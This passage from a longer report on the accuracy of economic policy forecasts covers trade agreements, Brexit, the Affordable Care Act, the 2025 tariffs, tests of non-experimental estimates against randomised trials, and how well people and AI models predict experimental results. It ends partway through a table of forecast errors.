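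The relation weakened in later years. Blanchard and Leigh suggest that forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or that cuts may have begun to do less damage. CPB, the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, repeated the analysis in *Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates* and found no evidence by this method that the effects of cuts were still larger than before the crisis.

### Trade agreements

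Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, economists forecast its effects with models of whole economies, in which consumers and firms in each industry respond to prices. They removed the tariffs from the models and calculated the new pattern of trade. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, concludes that three of the best-known models "drastically underestimated" NAFTA's impact on trade and largely failed to identify the industries it would affect most.

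In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe puts the average correlation between predicted and actual changes in trade by industry at about zero. One model's correlation was −0.12 for Mexico's imports from its two NAFTA partners between 1989 and 2009, measured relative to Mexican GDP. It predicted that chemical imports would fall by 2.7%, but they rose by 218.5%. A simple rule did better, with a correlation of 0.47. It predicts the most growth in industries where little-traded products make up a large share of trade before the agreement. The rule needs only data from before the agreement, but Kehoe and his co-authors came up with it after seeing which products had grown.

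These correlations compare a forecast of a policy's effect with the total change over 20 years, which includes changes that would have happened anyway. Kehoe's slides for the same talk, *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (2014), show how much this can matter. When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, a model's predictions of price changes had a correlation of −0.08 with the data. When Kehoe and colleagues added the other shocks that hit Spain that year, the correlation rose to 0.94. Much of the model's apparent failure on prices therefore came from leaving out those shocks. The model predicted government revenue accurately from the policy alone, with a correlation of 0.99.

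NAFTA's effects are hard to separate from other shocks to trade. The peso lost a third of its real value within months at the end of 1994, Mexico went into a severe recession, and the American economy boomed. *The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade and GDP* (Arnold 2003), a CBO paper, used a statistical model to remove these influences. It estimated that about 85% of the rise in American exports to Mexico between 1993 and 2001, and 91% of the rise in imports, would have happened without the agreement. Exports had nearly tripled at their peak, so the remaining 15% of the rise equals at most about 30% of their level before NAFTA. *Estimates of the Trade and Welfare Effects of NAFTA* (Caliendo and Parro 2012) used a newer trade model and estimated that the tariff cuts alone increased Mexico's trade within the bloc by 118%.

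The two estimates cover somewhat different trade flows, but they are so far apart that how bad the forecasts look depends on which one is used. One of the pre-NAFTA models predicted increases of 51% in Mexico's exports and 34% in its imports, relative to GDP. Those predictions look far too low compared with Caliendo and Parro's estimate, but about right or even too high compared with Arnold's.

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, propose a test that avoids this problem. If a model is right about the effect of tariffs, the difference between the observed change and its prediction must come from other shocks. If those shocks are unrelated to which products received tariffs, that difference should be uncorrelated with the tariffs. This is the same idea as checking whether β is zero, with products in place of countries. In simulations with a known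 right answer, the ordinary correlation between predictions and data sometimes improved when the model got worse.

Adão and colleagues applied the test to a model of the 2018–19 trade war between the United States and China. They couldn't reject its predictions for the prices and tariff revenues that determine American welfare, but they could reject versions with other settings. The result is encouraging for trade models, but it didn't test a forecast, because the model's builders had estimated it with data from the trade war itself.

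The same doubt applies to the claim that better models would have got NAFTA right, because the models offered as evidence were run after the outcome was known. In Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA*, the predictions of a newer model fitted to 1989 data have a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in import shares by industry, compared with 0.31 for an older model. Shikher attributes more than three quarters of the part of this gap that he could explain to better figures for non-tariff barriers such as quotas, which date from 1999–2001, years after the agreement began. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015), a preliminary draft, found that a model widely used for policy analysis also comes much closer than the original forecasts.

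Forecasts published before a policy takes effect are a fairer test of economists' accuracy than those made afterward. In 2007 the US International Trade Commission forecast the effects of a trade agreement with South Korea, which took effect in 2012. *Trade and Jobs* (Rosnick and Baker, 2016) compared the forecasts for 38 industries with how far trade departed from its earlier trend. It found no clear relation and concluded that the forecasts were not a useful guide.

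That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The baseline trend runs through the 2008 financial crisis, so the estimates are very noisy. If the forecasts were perfect, each extra point of forecast growth should go with one extra point of actual growth, giving an estimate of 1. The basic estimate for exports is −7.1 with a standard error of 7.6, which is only about one standard error from 1. When they screened out extreme cases, the export forecasts did look useless, with an estimate of about zero and a standard error of 0.12. The same screening gave an estimate of 0.7 for imports, with a standard error of 0.3, which is what one would expect from fairly good forecasts.

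### The Brexit vote

In May 2016, a month before the referendum on European Union membership, the UK Treasury forecast that a vote to leave would cause a recession. It predicted that after two years GDP would be 3.6% lower than after a vote to remain, or 6% lower in a more severe scenario. Britain voted to leave, the economy kept growing and unemployment fell. Many people concluded that the forecast was worthless.

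The growth figures alone can't settle that. The economists Benjamin Born, Gernot Müller, Moritz Schularick and Petr Sedláček estimated how much the economy would have grown after a vote to remain, using a weighted group of comparison countries. The technique is called synthetic control. They chose weights so that the weighted average of other countries' GDP followed British GDP closely before the referendum. After the vote, the same average stands in for Britain without it:

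estimated B = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + ... + wₙYₙ,

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the other countries' GDP and the weights add up to 1. The method assumes that the old relationship would have continued and that the vote did little to the comparison countries.

By the end of 2018, British GDP was 1.7% to 2.5% below the comparison group's. So the vote reduced output. Strong growth elsewhere suggests that Britain would otherwise have done well. The Treasury's forecast loss of 3.6% was about 1.4 to 2.1 times the estimated loss. Some of the excess may come from wrong assumptions about how policymakers would respond. The Bank of England cut interest rates six weeks after the vote, and the government waited nine months before giving formal notice that it was leaving.

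In 2025, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that Brexit had reduced British GDP by 6% to 8%. By their estimate, forecasts made around the referendum were about right for the first five years but underestimated the loss over the decade. A forecaster can therefore overstate a policy's effect after two years and still underestimate it after ten.

### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and created marketplaces for subsidised private insurance. In March 2010, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the law would reduce the number of uninsured people in 2016 by about 30 million, and that 21 million people would be insured through the marketplaces. In early 2016, the federal health department estimated that about 20 million people had gained coverage. The marketplaces had about half as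 many customers as forecast.

The policy error is unusually easy to measure in this case. CBO had assumed that every state would expand Medicaid, but in 2012 the Supreme Court allowed states to refuse, and about 20 still had not expanded it at the start of 2016. After the ruling, CBO revised its forecast and projected that about 3 million fewer people would gain coverage. That leaves about 7 million of the 10 million shortfall unexplained by the ruling.

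Most of the 7 million is probably effect error, and the true effect error may be larger because the health department's 20 million is a change over time. The job market improved over the same years, so some of those people would have gotten insurance through work anyway. CBO reviewed its later forecasts in 2017 and found that it had expected too many people in the marketplaces and too few in Medicaid. A forecast of total coverage would have looked more accurate than either part, since the two errors partly cancel.

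### The 2025 tariffs

In April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Budget Lab at Yale University estimated that the tariffs announced so far that year would bring the average tariff rate to 22.5%, raise consumer prices by 2.3% in the short run and reduce growth in 2025 by about 0.9 percentage points. Many economists expected similar or worse effects.

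*Why didn't Trump's tariffs crash the economy in 2025?* (Frankel, 2025) reviewed the results at the end of the year. Inflation was 2.7% in November, the same as a year earlier, and unemployment had risen from 4.1% to 4.6%. Frankel warns that a government shutdown disrupted the price data and may have made inflation look lower than it was. This adds another source of error, because the formula treats the outcome as known.

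The tariffs could have raised prices even though inflation was unchanged. Frankel cites research by Alberto Cavallo and co-authors, who tracked thousands of products at large retailers and found that prices of the affected goods rose by about 5.4%. This put overall consumer prices 0.7% higher than they would otherwise have been.

The forecast of 2.3% exceeded the estimate of 0.7% by 1.6 points. Part of this gap is policy error, because the government postponed many tariffs, rolled some back and exempted many goods from Mexico and Canada. Frankel puts the average tariff rate at 18%, up from 2%, a rise of about 16 points, whereas the Budget Lab had assumed about 20. If the effect on prices is proportional to the tariff, the forecast for the actual tariffs would have been about 1.8%. In that case, the lower tariffs account for about 0.5 points of the gap, and the remaining 1.1 points are effect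 error.

But importers may have paid much less than 18%. Brookings' early 2026 commentary *Four reasons Trump's economic agenda hasn't tanked the economy* mentions evasion, rerouting through other countries and delays, and puts the rise in tariff revenue at less than $200 billion. Americans import more than $3 trillion of goods a year, so tariffs 16 points higher would bring in nearly $500 billion over a full year if they kept buying the same things. If the rate importers actually paid rose by only 10 points, the forecast would shrink to 1.15%, leaving less than half a point of effect error.

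Stockpiling explains some of what remains. Companies rushed in goods before the tariffs began, and most retailers probably held their prices until those stocks ran out. Frankel cites an estimate that this directly saved at most $6.5 billion, or 13% of the new tariff bill through May. He gives more weight to American firms temporarily accepting lower profits instead of passing on the full cost. Foreign exporters had not lowered their prices to compensate.

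Two other explanations apply more to growth than to prices. First, trading partners barely retaliated, which spared American exporters. This counts as policy error if a forecaster had assumed retaliation. Second, investment in AI boomed, which is part of the baseline. Brookings cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figure that the boom made up about 40% of GDP growth through August 2025. If GDP was growing at about 2% a year, the boom was adding about 0.8 percentage points, which would hide nearly all of a forecast loss of 0.9 points. It would hide less if forecasters had already included some of the boom in their baselines.

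The Brookings commentary says that predictions of a crash were wrong. It considers whether mainstream models overstate the harm from tariffs or underrate how well a large and diverse economy absorbs shocks, but says it is too early to tell. Frankel thinks the tariffs' effects were mostly delayed or masked, and expected more of them in 2026.

In early 2026, unemployment was still below 5% and GDP was growing at a moderate pace, according to Brookings. This is evidence against forecasts of an immediate slump, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the tariffs, because growth might have been higher without them. The price evidence is more informative and suggests forecasters were right about the direction of the effect but overstated its size in the first year. If firms keep accepting lower profits for several years, it will become hard to tell whether the predicted price increases are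 delayed or the forecasts were wrong.

### What forecasters said about their uncertainty

Official bodies often publish ranges for outcomes such as inflation, as in the Bank of England's fan charts, but much less often for the effects of policies. CBO gave single numbers for the Affordable Care Act. The IMF's forecasts only implied an effect of austerity, which Blanchard and Leigh had to infer. Among the cases here, the clearest exceptions are the stimulus, Brexit and trade forecasts, but none stated the probability that the true effect would fall inside its range, which rules out the usual check of whether ranges contain the true effect as often as stated.

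The ranges economists do give look too narrow. The Treasury's two scenarios for Brexit ran from 3.6% to 6%, and the later estimate for about the same horizon was 1.7% to 2.5%. Before NAFTA, one research team ran its model with two different assumptions about production and predicted that Mexico's exports would rise by 11% or 14% relative to GDP. They actually rose by 120%. Much of that increase had other causes, but the three-point gap between the two predictions gave little indication of how far off both might be.

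These are also cases that people argued about, so they probably include more large misses than a random sample of forecasts would. Scoring a forecast against a later estimate also makes any forecaster look overconfident, because the estimate has errors too. If the errors are normally distributed and the later estimate is as uncertain as the forecast, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges will contain that estimate only about 64% of the time.

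The stimulus has the best-documented ranges, all for the number of extra people in work in the last quarter of 2010.

| Estimate | Range | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Romer and Bernstein, January 2009 | 3.3 to 4.1 million | 0.8 million |
| CBO, February 2011 | 1.3 to 3.5 million | 2.2 million |
| CBO, February 2012 | 0.6 to 3.5 million | 2.9 million |

Romer and Bernstein based their range on how much their estimates varied from quarter to quarter, so it leaves out most of the doubt about whether a dollar of stimulus does as much as they assumed. CBO chose its ranges to cover the views of most economists. More than a year after the quarter ended, when the money had been spent and the employment figures published, CBO's range was more than three times as wide as the one Romer and Bernstein had given before the law passed.

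## Can anything short of an experiment reproduce an experiment's answer?

Nobody ran an experiment on Brexit or NAFTA, so the figures used as their true effects came from other methods, such as comparison with a weighted average of similar countries. Those methods can be wrong too. Economists can measure how wrong by starting with a randomised experiment, setting aside its control group, estimating the effect another way, and comparing the result with the experiment's.

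In an invented example, people who took a training course earn $9,000 a year on average and the control group earns $8,000, so the effect is $1,000. An analyst who can't see the control group uses survey data to estimate that the trainees would have earned $8,600 without the course, which makes the effect $400. Both calculations start from the same $9,000, so it cancels:

error in the effect = control group's average − analyst's estimate of it = 8,000 − 8,600 = −600.

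The design therefore tests how well a method estimates Y(0), the outcome without the policy. For a policy that was never enacted, the missing outcome is Y(1), the outcome with the policy. Y(0) should be easier to estimate, because researchers can observe many people outside the programme.

### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tried this on the National Supported Work programme, which offered up to a year of supervised training and then help finding a job. The women who took part were on welfare, and the men were former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. Applicants got places by lottery, and comparing winners with losers showed that the programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. The men's figure came from only 722 people and had a standard error of roughly $480, so the benchmark was quite uncertain.

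LaLonde then replaced the control groups with people from two national surveys. They were older and better educated than the trainees, and far more of them were married. The men in the two surveys earned an average of about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, before the training, compared with about $3,000 for the trainees. LaLonde also made four smaller comparison groups by dropping the people who looked least like trainees, such as those who had a job.

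He applied seven statistical methods to each of the six groups. The simplest compared average earnings. Others adjusted for age, education and race, or compared the growth in earnings since 1975 instead of the level. As Imbens and Xu recount, the estimates were often large and negative, implying that training had lowered earnings, and they varied widely between methods. With the real control group, all seven methods gave about the same answer.

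The methods failed because the groups had so little in common. When a regression uses data on men who mostly earned far more to estimate the later earnings of a man who earned $3,000, it has to extend a straight line into a region with few observations. Comparing growth in earnings has a different weakness, because people often sign up for training after a temporary setback such as losing a job, and their earnings would have partly recovered anyway.

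LaLonde also tried more elaborate models that included the decision to enrol. They came somewhat closer, but he still described the results as a "considerable range of imprecise estimates". An analyst without the benchmark would have had no good way to choose among these numbers, since a model's fit to the earnings data was little guide to whether it got the effect right. *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) notes that LaLonde's thesis advisers, Orley Ashenfelter and David Card, had concluded a year before his paper that randomised trials were necessary.

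### Agreement between methods

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported that better methods could recover the right answer from LaLonde's data. They used the propensity score, which is the probability that a person with given characteristics enters the programme:

e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x).

People with the same score can differ in age or schooling, but on average the trainees and non-trainees among them have the same mix of recorded characteristics. Dehejia and Wahba discarded survey members whose scores were lower than every trainee's, then compared the trainees with those remaining who had similar scores. Their estimates came close to the experiment's.

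But they had also changed the sample. To use two years of prior earnings instead of one, they kept only the men with earnings data for 1974, 62% of LaLonde's trainees. The experimental benchmark for these men was $1,794, more than twice the original. In 2005 Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd applied similar methods to LaLonde's full sample and to another subsample, and the success mostly disappeared. Dehejia replied that each sample needed its own model of who enters the programme. That is a fair technical point, but an analyst without an experiment would have trouble knowing when the model was good enough.

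Imbens and Xu reran the comparison with about ten methods, including several based on machine learning. They first trimmed the data so that every remaining trainee had a comparable survey member, a condition called overlap. With one of the two surveys, the estimates clustered around the benchmark for the trimmed sample, $1,911. With the other, the estimates also moved closer together, but all were negative, while the benchmark was $306. Only 80 trainees remained in that sample, so chance could explain the gap. But in LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern methods also gave fairly similar estimates, most of them negative.

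The methods can agree and still be wrong because they share an assumption. They all assume that, without the programme, trainees would have earned the same as people in the comparison group with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose that trainees would have earned $1,000 less than survey members of the same age, education and past earnings, because of a criminal record that the survey didn't record. Every method would then underestimate the effect by about $1,000. If an AI adviser runs five such analyses and reports a narrow range of results, the range measures how much the choice of formula matters but leaves out the error that all five share.

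A placebo test can sometimes expose this shared error. The analyst estimates the programme's "effect" on something it can't have affected, such as earnings before it began, so the right answer is zero. When Imbens and Xu did this with 1975 earnings, every non-experimental method found a large negative effect, even in the sample where the main estimates had matched the experiment. This failure may only mean that it is important to adjust for 1975 earnings, which the test has to leave out, so it doesn't prove that the main estimates were biased. Still, without the experiment, a careful analyst would have had little reason to trust estimates that happened to be right.

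The match on the average effect also did not extend to individual trainees. In the untrimmed version of the successful sample, one machine-learning method reproduced the average effect well. But its estimates for individual trainees, given their characteristics, ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, while the same kind of analysis on the experimental data gave a range of −$236 to $3,817. The method would have seriously misled a minister deciding who should get a training place.

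Some data do pass a placebo test. Imbens and Xu cite a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that researchers used to study how winning money affects work. Chance played a large part in how much each player won, and the survey recorded six years of earlier earnings.

### Many experiments at once

One training programme isn't enough to show how often a method works. The largest medical collection of such comparisons is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce the results of clinical trials using American insurance records. In 2023 Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported on 32 trials. For each trial, they looked for patients who met its entry rules and had started the drug or its comparator in ordinary care. They balanced the two groups by propensity score and compared their outcomes.

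The correlation between the trials' results and the emulations' results was 0.82. The emulation's estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases. An unbiased emulation exactly as precise as the trial would fall inside it about 83% of the time, because both have sampling error. So the emulations and trials disagreed more than chance would produce.

How closely the team could imitate a trial made a large difference. Insurance records can't reproduce some trials well, such as those that begin treatment in hospital or take patients off their existing drugs at the start.

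| | Correlation with the trial | Estimate inside the trial's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials that the team could imitate closely | 0.93 | 88% |
| 16 trials that it couldn't | 0.53 | about half |

This suggests that much of the disagreement came from answering a slightly different question. But the team split the trials this way after seeing the results, and 16 trials is a small number, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. Many of these trials also compared one drug with another, and a doctor's choice between two similar drugs probably depends less on hidden differences between patients than a person's choice to enter a training programme does.

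Adjusting for known differences between people can still leave a large error when the hidden differences are large. Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer examined 663 advertising experiments at Facebook, with more than 5,000 facts about each user to adjust for. For early signs of interest, such as page views, the median increase from an advertisement was 29% in the experiments, but 83% when estimated with a machine-learning method that relied on adjustment instead of random assignment. Facebook chooses whom to show an advertisement partly from bidding data that the researchers didn't have, so users who saw it were already more likely to respond.

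### Digital twins

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, returned to LaLonde's subject with much better data: American income tax records from 1999 to 2025 and the results of 37 randomised trials of training and employment programmes. For each trial, they trained a model on people who had never taken part, using five years of earnings along with industry, family and neighbourhood. They then predicted what each participant would have earned without the programme. This prediction is the participant's "digital twin", and the estimated effect is the participants' actual earnings minus their twins'. The models used no data from the trials' control groups.

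For Year Up United, which gives young adults five months of classes and a six-month internship, the trial found a gain of $9,627 a year, and the estimate from the twins was $10,116. For a subsidised jobs scheme in Los Angeles, the figures were $2,004 and $1,913. Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.93.

Chetty and colleagues tested whether the method was free of bias, and it wasn't. They then did something more useful for calibration, which was to measure how large the bias usually is. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the twins' estimates and the trials' was $2,333. Part of that is sampling error in the trials' control groups, typically $1,366, and in the twins themselves, typically $795. Squared errors from independent sources add up, so the bias is what remains after subtracting:

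√(2,333² − 1,366² − 795²) ≈ $1,717.

With the sampling error that an estimate would have in practice added back, the twins method's total typical error is $2,073, slightly less than the trials' own $2,126. This assumes the method uses larger groups of participants than a trial does, which is usually realistic. With the same participants as in the trials, its typical error is $2,257, slightly more than the trials'.

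They also ran LaLonde's regression on the same 37 trials, which shows what improved. The table gives the typical bias with sampling error removed.

| Method and comparison sample | LaLonde's variables | Longer work histories and other added data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, survey-sized sample | $4,485 | $3,365 |
| Regression, tax records | $3,746 | $2,698 |
| Machine learning, tax records | $3,279 | $1,717 |

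Neither better data nor a more flexible model would have been enough on its own. This fits the Facebook result, where the model was flexible and had plenty of data, but the data lacked the information used to decide who saw the advertisement.

For a programme without a trial, Chetty and colleagues propose an interval of $4,063 either side of the estimate. If the biases follow a normal distribution, such intervals should contain the true effect at least 95% of the time on average. Few other intervals for effects no trial has measured have widths based on measured errors. The interval depends on the assumption that the bias in the new case comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials, a more precise form of the resemblance assumption.

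There are reasons to be careful with it. Nine of the 37 trials come from a single evaluation of Year Up United, so those nine may share biases, and the full set may amount to fewer than 37 independent tests. When Chetty and colleagues left out the welfare-to-work and subsidised-employment evaluations, their estimate of the typical bias fell to zero. They take this to mean that $1,717 is cautious for ordinary training programmes. It also means that the bias depends on the kind of programme, so it could be larger than $1,717 for a kind that the trials don't cover. They restrict their claim to training programmes for adults with some work history. *Using Big Data to Understand What Works*, from the Social Finance Institute, a partner in the work, describes the method's estimates as being as reliable as those from randomised trials, without that restriction. Chetty also leads an organisation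 that uses these methods to invest in training programmes.

A typical error of about $2,000 still lets an analyst pick out very good programmes, because the effects in the 37 trials varied a lot, with a standard deviation of $5,699 after removing sampling error. But it is too large to tell an average programme from a useless one. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* combines 56 randomised American studies and finds an average gain of only about $1,000 a year for each person offered a place, about half the typical error.

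Digital twins can't forecast the effects of a programme that doesn't exist yet. The method estimates only what participants would have earned without the programme, so it needs their actual earnings for comparison.

### Predicting the outcome under the policy

Forecasting an untried policy means predicting Y(1), the outcome under the policy, without seeing anyone live under it. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested an economic model on this task in 2006. From the late 1990s, Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government introduced it first in 320 randomly chosen villages, with another 186 as a control group. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children, using no data from after the programme began, and then simulated the payments.

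Such a model can forecast the effect of a payment that no family in its data has ever received because a payment for attending school changes a family's options in much the same way as other things that already vary. Let y be the family's income without the child's earnings, w what the child could earn by working, and s the payment. The family has y + s if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. A family with no payment, an income of y + s and a child who could earn w − s has the same two options:

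- school: y + s
- work: (y + s) + (w − s) = y + w

Suppose a family has 500 pesos, the child could earn 300 by working, and the government pays 100 if the child attends school. The family then has 600 pesos with school or 800 with work. An unsubsidised family with 600 pesos whose child could earn 200 has the same choice. If 70% of such unsubsidised families send their children to school, the model predicts 70% attendance among families like the first once they are offered the payment. This assumes that the two groups care equally about education and that parents treat a government payment like any other money.

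Todd and Wolpin found that their full model's predictions tracked the experimental effects. In a 2008 paper, they used a simpler method, close to the one above, whose predictions were fairly close to the experimental results for girls aged 12 to 15 but tended to be too high for boys. Todd and Wolpin also used their full model to design a different payment schedule, which it predicted would increase schooling more for a similar cost. That forecast is much closer to what a minister usually wants, but the experiment couldn't test it directly.

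This is probably the best precedent for forecasting a policy that nobody has tried, because the model had to predict the policy's effect from behaviour observed without it. But it covers one programme and a few groups of children, which is far too little to estimate how often such a model's 80% intervals would contain the truth. School payments are also easy to express as changes in income and wages, while it's much less clear which existing variation could stand in for a mask mandate.

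Daniel McFadden made an earlier forecast of this kind, without an experiment, for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. His team surveyed commuters in 1972, before the system was in full operation, and estimated how travel time and cost affected their choices between cars and buses. The model gives each option a score V that falls with time and cost, and the probability of choosing option i is

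P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

To add a new option, the forecaster calculates its score and includes it in the sum. For a commuter with scores of 2 for the car and 0.5 for the bus, the probabilities are 82% and 18%. Adding a train with a score of 0 gives the train 10% and lowers the car and bus to 74% and 16%. Choices between cars and buses don't show how much people like trains themselves, so the forecaster has to make an assumption about that.

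McFadden's team predicted that 6.3% of the commuters in their sample would use BART, while the official forecast was 15%. When they interviewed the commuters again in 1975, the share was 6.2%. McFadden later said they had been lucky to get so close, given the forecast's standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. An 80% interval would have run from about 3% to 9.5%. That range is a fairer measure of the model's accuracy, and it still excludes the official forecast.

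This forecast could be graded without a control group because BART would have had no riders if it hadn't been built. Y(0) is therefore zero, and the number of riders equals BART's effect on that number. The same survey would be much less useful for grading a forecast of BART's effect on driving, since driving might have changed between 1972 and 1975 anyway.

### When the analyst already knows the benchmark

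LaLonde's data have been public for many years, so anyone trying a new method on them can look up the right answer first. Suppose an analyst tries ten methods, each with a one-in-five chance of landing near the benchmark by luck. If the methods are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real methods aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but choosing the sample and the variables adds many more opportunities. This can happen without cheating, because an analyst who gets −$3,000 will look for a mistake, while one who gets $1,800 will probably stop looking. Imbens and Xu describe the combination of Dehejia and Wahba's sample with one of the two surveys as an apparent outlier in how well it recovers the experiment's answer. Most later papers on methods use that combination.

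Hiding the control group from the computer solves only part of this problem. Todd and Wolpin built their model without data from after the programme began, but evaluators had already published PROGRESA's effects. Chetty and colleagues tuned their models without the trials' results, so the algorithm could not fit the benchmarks, but people still chose the variables and the comparison groups, and several of the trials had reported years earlier. Still, a single procedure is much less likely to match 37 benchmarks by luck than to match one, so their result is stronger evidence than any success on LaLonde's data alone.

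In 2008 Thomas Cook, William Shadish and Vivian Wong argued that the people who produce the non-experimental estimate shouldn't know the experiment's result. The surest way to ensure this is to finish the estimate before the experiment has a result. In 2019 Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues used insurance records to predict the outcome of CAROLINA, a trial of two diabetes drugs that was still unpublished. They estimated that one drug's rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths would be 9% lower than the other's, with a 95% interval from 21% lower to 5% higher. The trial found a rate 2% lower.

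## How well do people and AI models predict experiments before the results are known?

The forecast of the diabetes trial was one prediction about one result. Economists have been collecting many such forecasts from people since 2020, and more recently from AI models.

### People

Much of the evidence on human predictions comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite others to predict its results before they are known. Its studies have covered cash payments in Chicago, water-saving messages in Andalusia and psychological support for mothers in Nigeria. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which had 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Sixty-six of the projects had results.

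The forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect, because treatments they expected to do more usually did more. Suppose three job programmes raise employment by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and the average forecasts are 3, 5 and 9. Every forecast is more than double the actual effect, but a minister who picked the programme with the highest forecast would still pick the most effective one.

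An analyst can also correct a known bias. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with accurate records. A simple way to shrink a forecast is

adjusted forecast = benchmark + k × (crowd's average − benchmark),

where the benchmark is a realistic effect for that kind of programme, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst estimates from earlier forecasts with known results. If similar programmes have raised employment by 2 points, the crowd predicts 10 and k is 0.4, the adjusted forecast is 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 points. Asking more people would not have the same effect, because averaging can't remove an optimism that everyone shares.

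Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field made no difference. Some forecasters did well in study after study, and DellaVigna and Vivalt call them "superforecasters". Past accuracy therefore seems a better reason to trust a forecaster than their job title.

Human forecasters' confidence was associated with lower accuracy. A ministry that consulted ten economists and relied mostly on the most confident would therefore probably do worse than if it weighted all ten equally.

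*Forecasting Social Science* finds that people's forecasts are informative. But *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) finds that behavioural scientists predicted no better than simple rules and models, and often worse. They also overestimated how well behavioural interventions work. Matching human experts may therefore be a low bar for an AI model, and comparison with simple rules may be a harder test.

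### Getting the ranking right and the size wrong

In at least one study, an AI model predicted experimental results about as well as a group of human experts. For *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked two OpenAI models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, was 0.07.

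A much larger test used 70 survey experiments, in which researchers had shown different messages or questions to randomly chosen groups of Americans and compared their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each version of the survey as a representative sample of Americans would, rather than asking it for the effects directly. The forecast was the difference between the average simulated answers to each version.

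In the working paper, which covered 476 effects, the correlation between GPT-4's forecasts and the results was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the model's training data. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations were again strong, including for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people.

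The *Nature* version also tested 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are experiments that try many treatments at once on the same outcome. Correlations were lower for these effects, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may be lower partly because the treatments in a megastudy have the same aim, so their effects differ less and are harder to rank.

Like the people on the prediction platform, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. Correlations can't show this, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. If the real effects are 2, 4 and 6 points and a model forecasts 6, 12 and 18, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the forecasts miss by 4, 8 and 12 points. Forecasting no effect each time would halve those errors.

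Even after an ideal rescaling, predictions with a correlation of 0.85 have a typical error of about 53% of the spread of the effects (√(1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.53). That accuracy is enough to shortlist messages for a campaign, but a finance ministry deciding whether a programme is worth its cost needs to know the size of the effect and roughly how wrong the estimate might be.

### Forecasts from registered plans

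In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested forecasts by both people and AI models. Economists often register a plan before they have results, stating what they will do, to whom, and what they will measure. Vivalt collected such plans for papers whose results first became public in 2026. The papers include experiments on property-tax appeals, HIV medication, and AI tutoring in Sierra Leone. Two of the papers evaluate actual policies rather than randomised experiments, one on school phone bans and the other on rules against buying sugary drinks with food assistance.

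Two AI models turned the plans into questions without seeing the results. A typical question was by how many percentage points a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who buy something. Most of the 14,103 questions they produced didn't correspond to a single number in the finished paper. After further screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The reviewers who judged how well each question matched a result hadn't seen the forecasts.

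Vivalt then gave the plans and questions to six models, with no web access, and asked each for an average forecast and a range. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its training data ended, so the newest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got the fewest questions, 862 from 21 papers released since May 2026.

Vivalt divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies across people, so that effects on test scores could be compared with effects on sales or health. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. That is about one point on a school test where pupils' scores have an SD of 20 points. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has an SD of √(p(1 − p)), so if half of a group has a job, the SD is 0.5 and an error of 0.053 SD is about 2.7 percentage points.

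The average error was 0.098 SD, nearly twice the median, because a few papers had much larger errors than the rest. Vivalt's main score, the mean squared error, gives these large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging within each paper and then across papers. On the 21 newest papers, the table compares the six models with two simple rules of always forecasting zero and always forecasting the mean effect found in the other papers. The last column covers the 19 papers that allowed an adjustment for sampling error.

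| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
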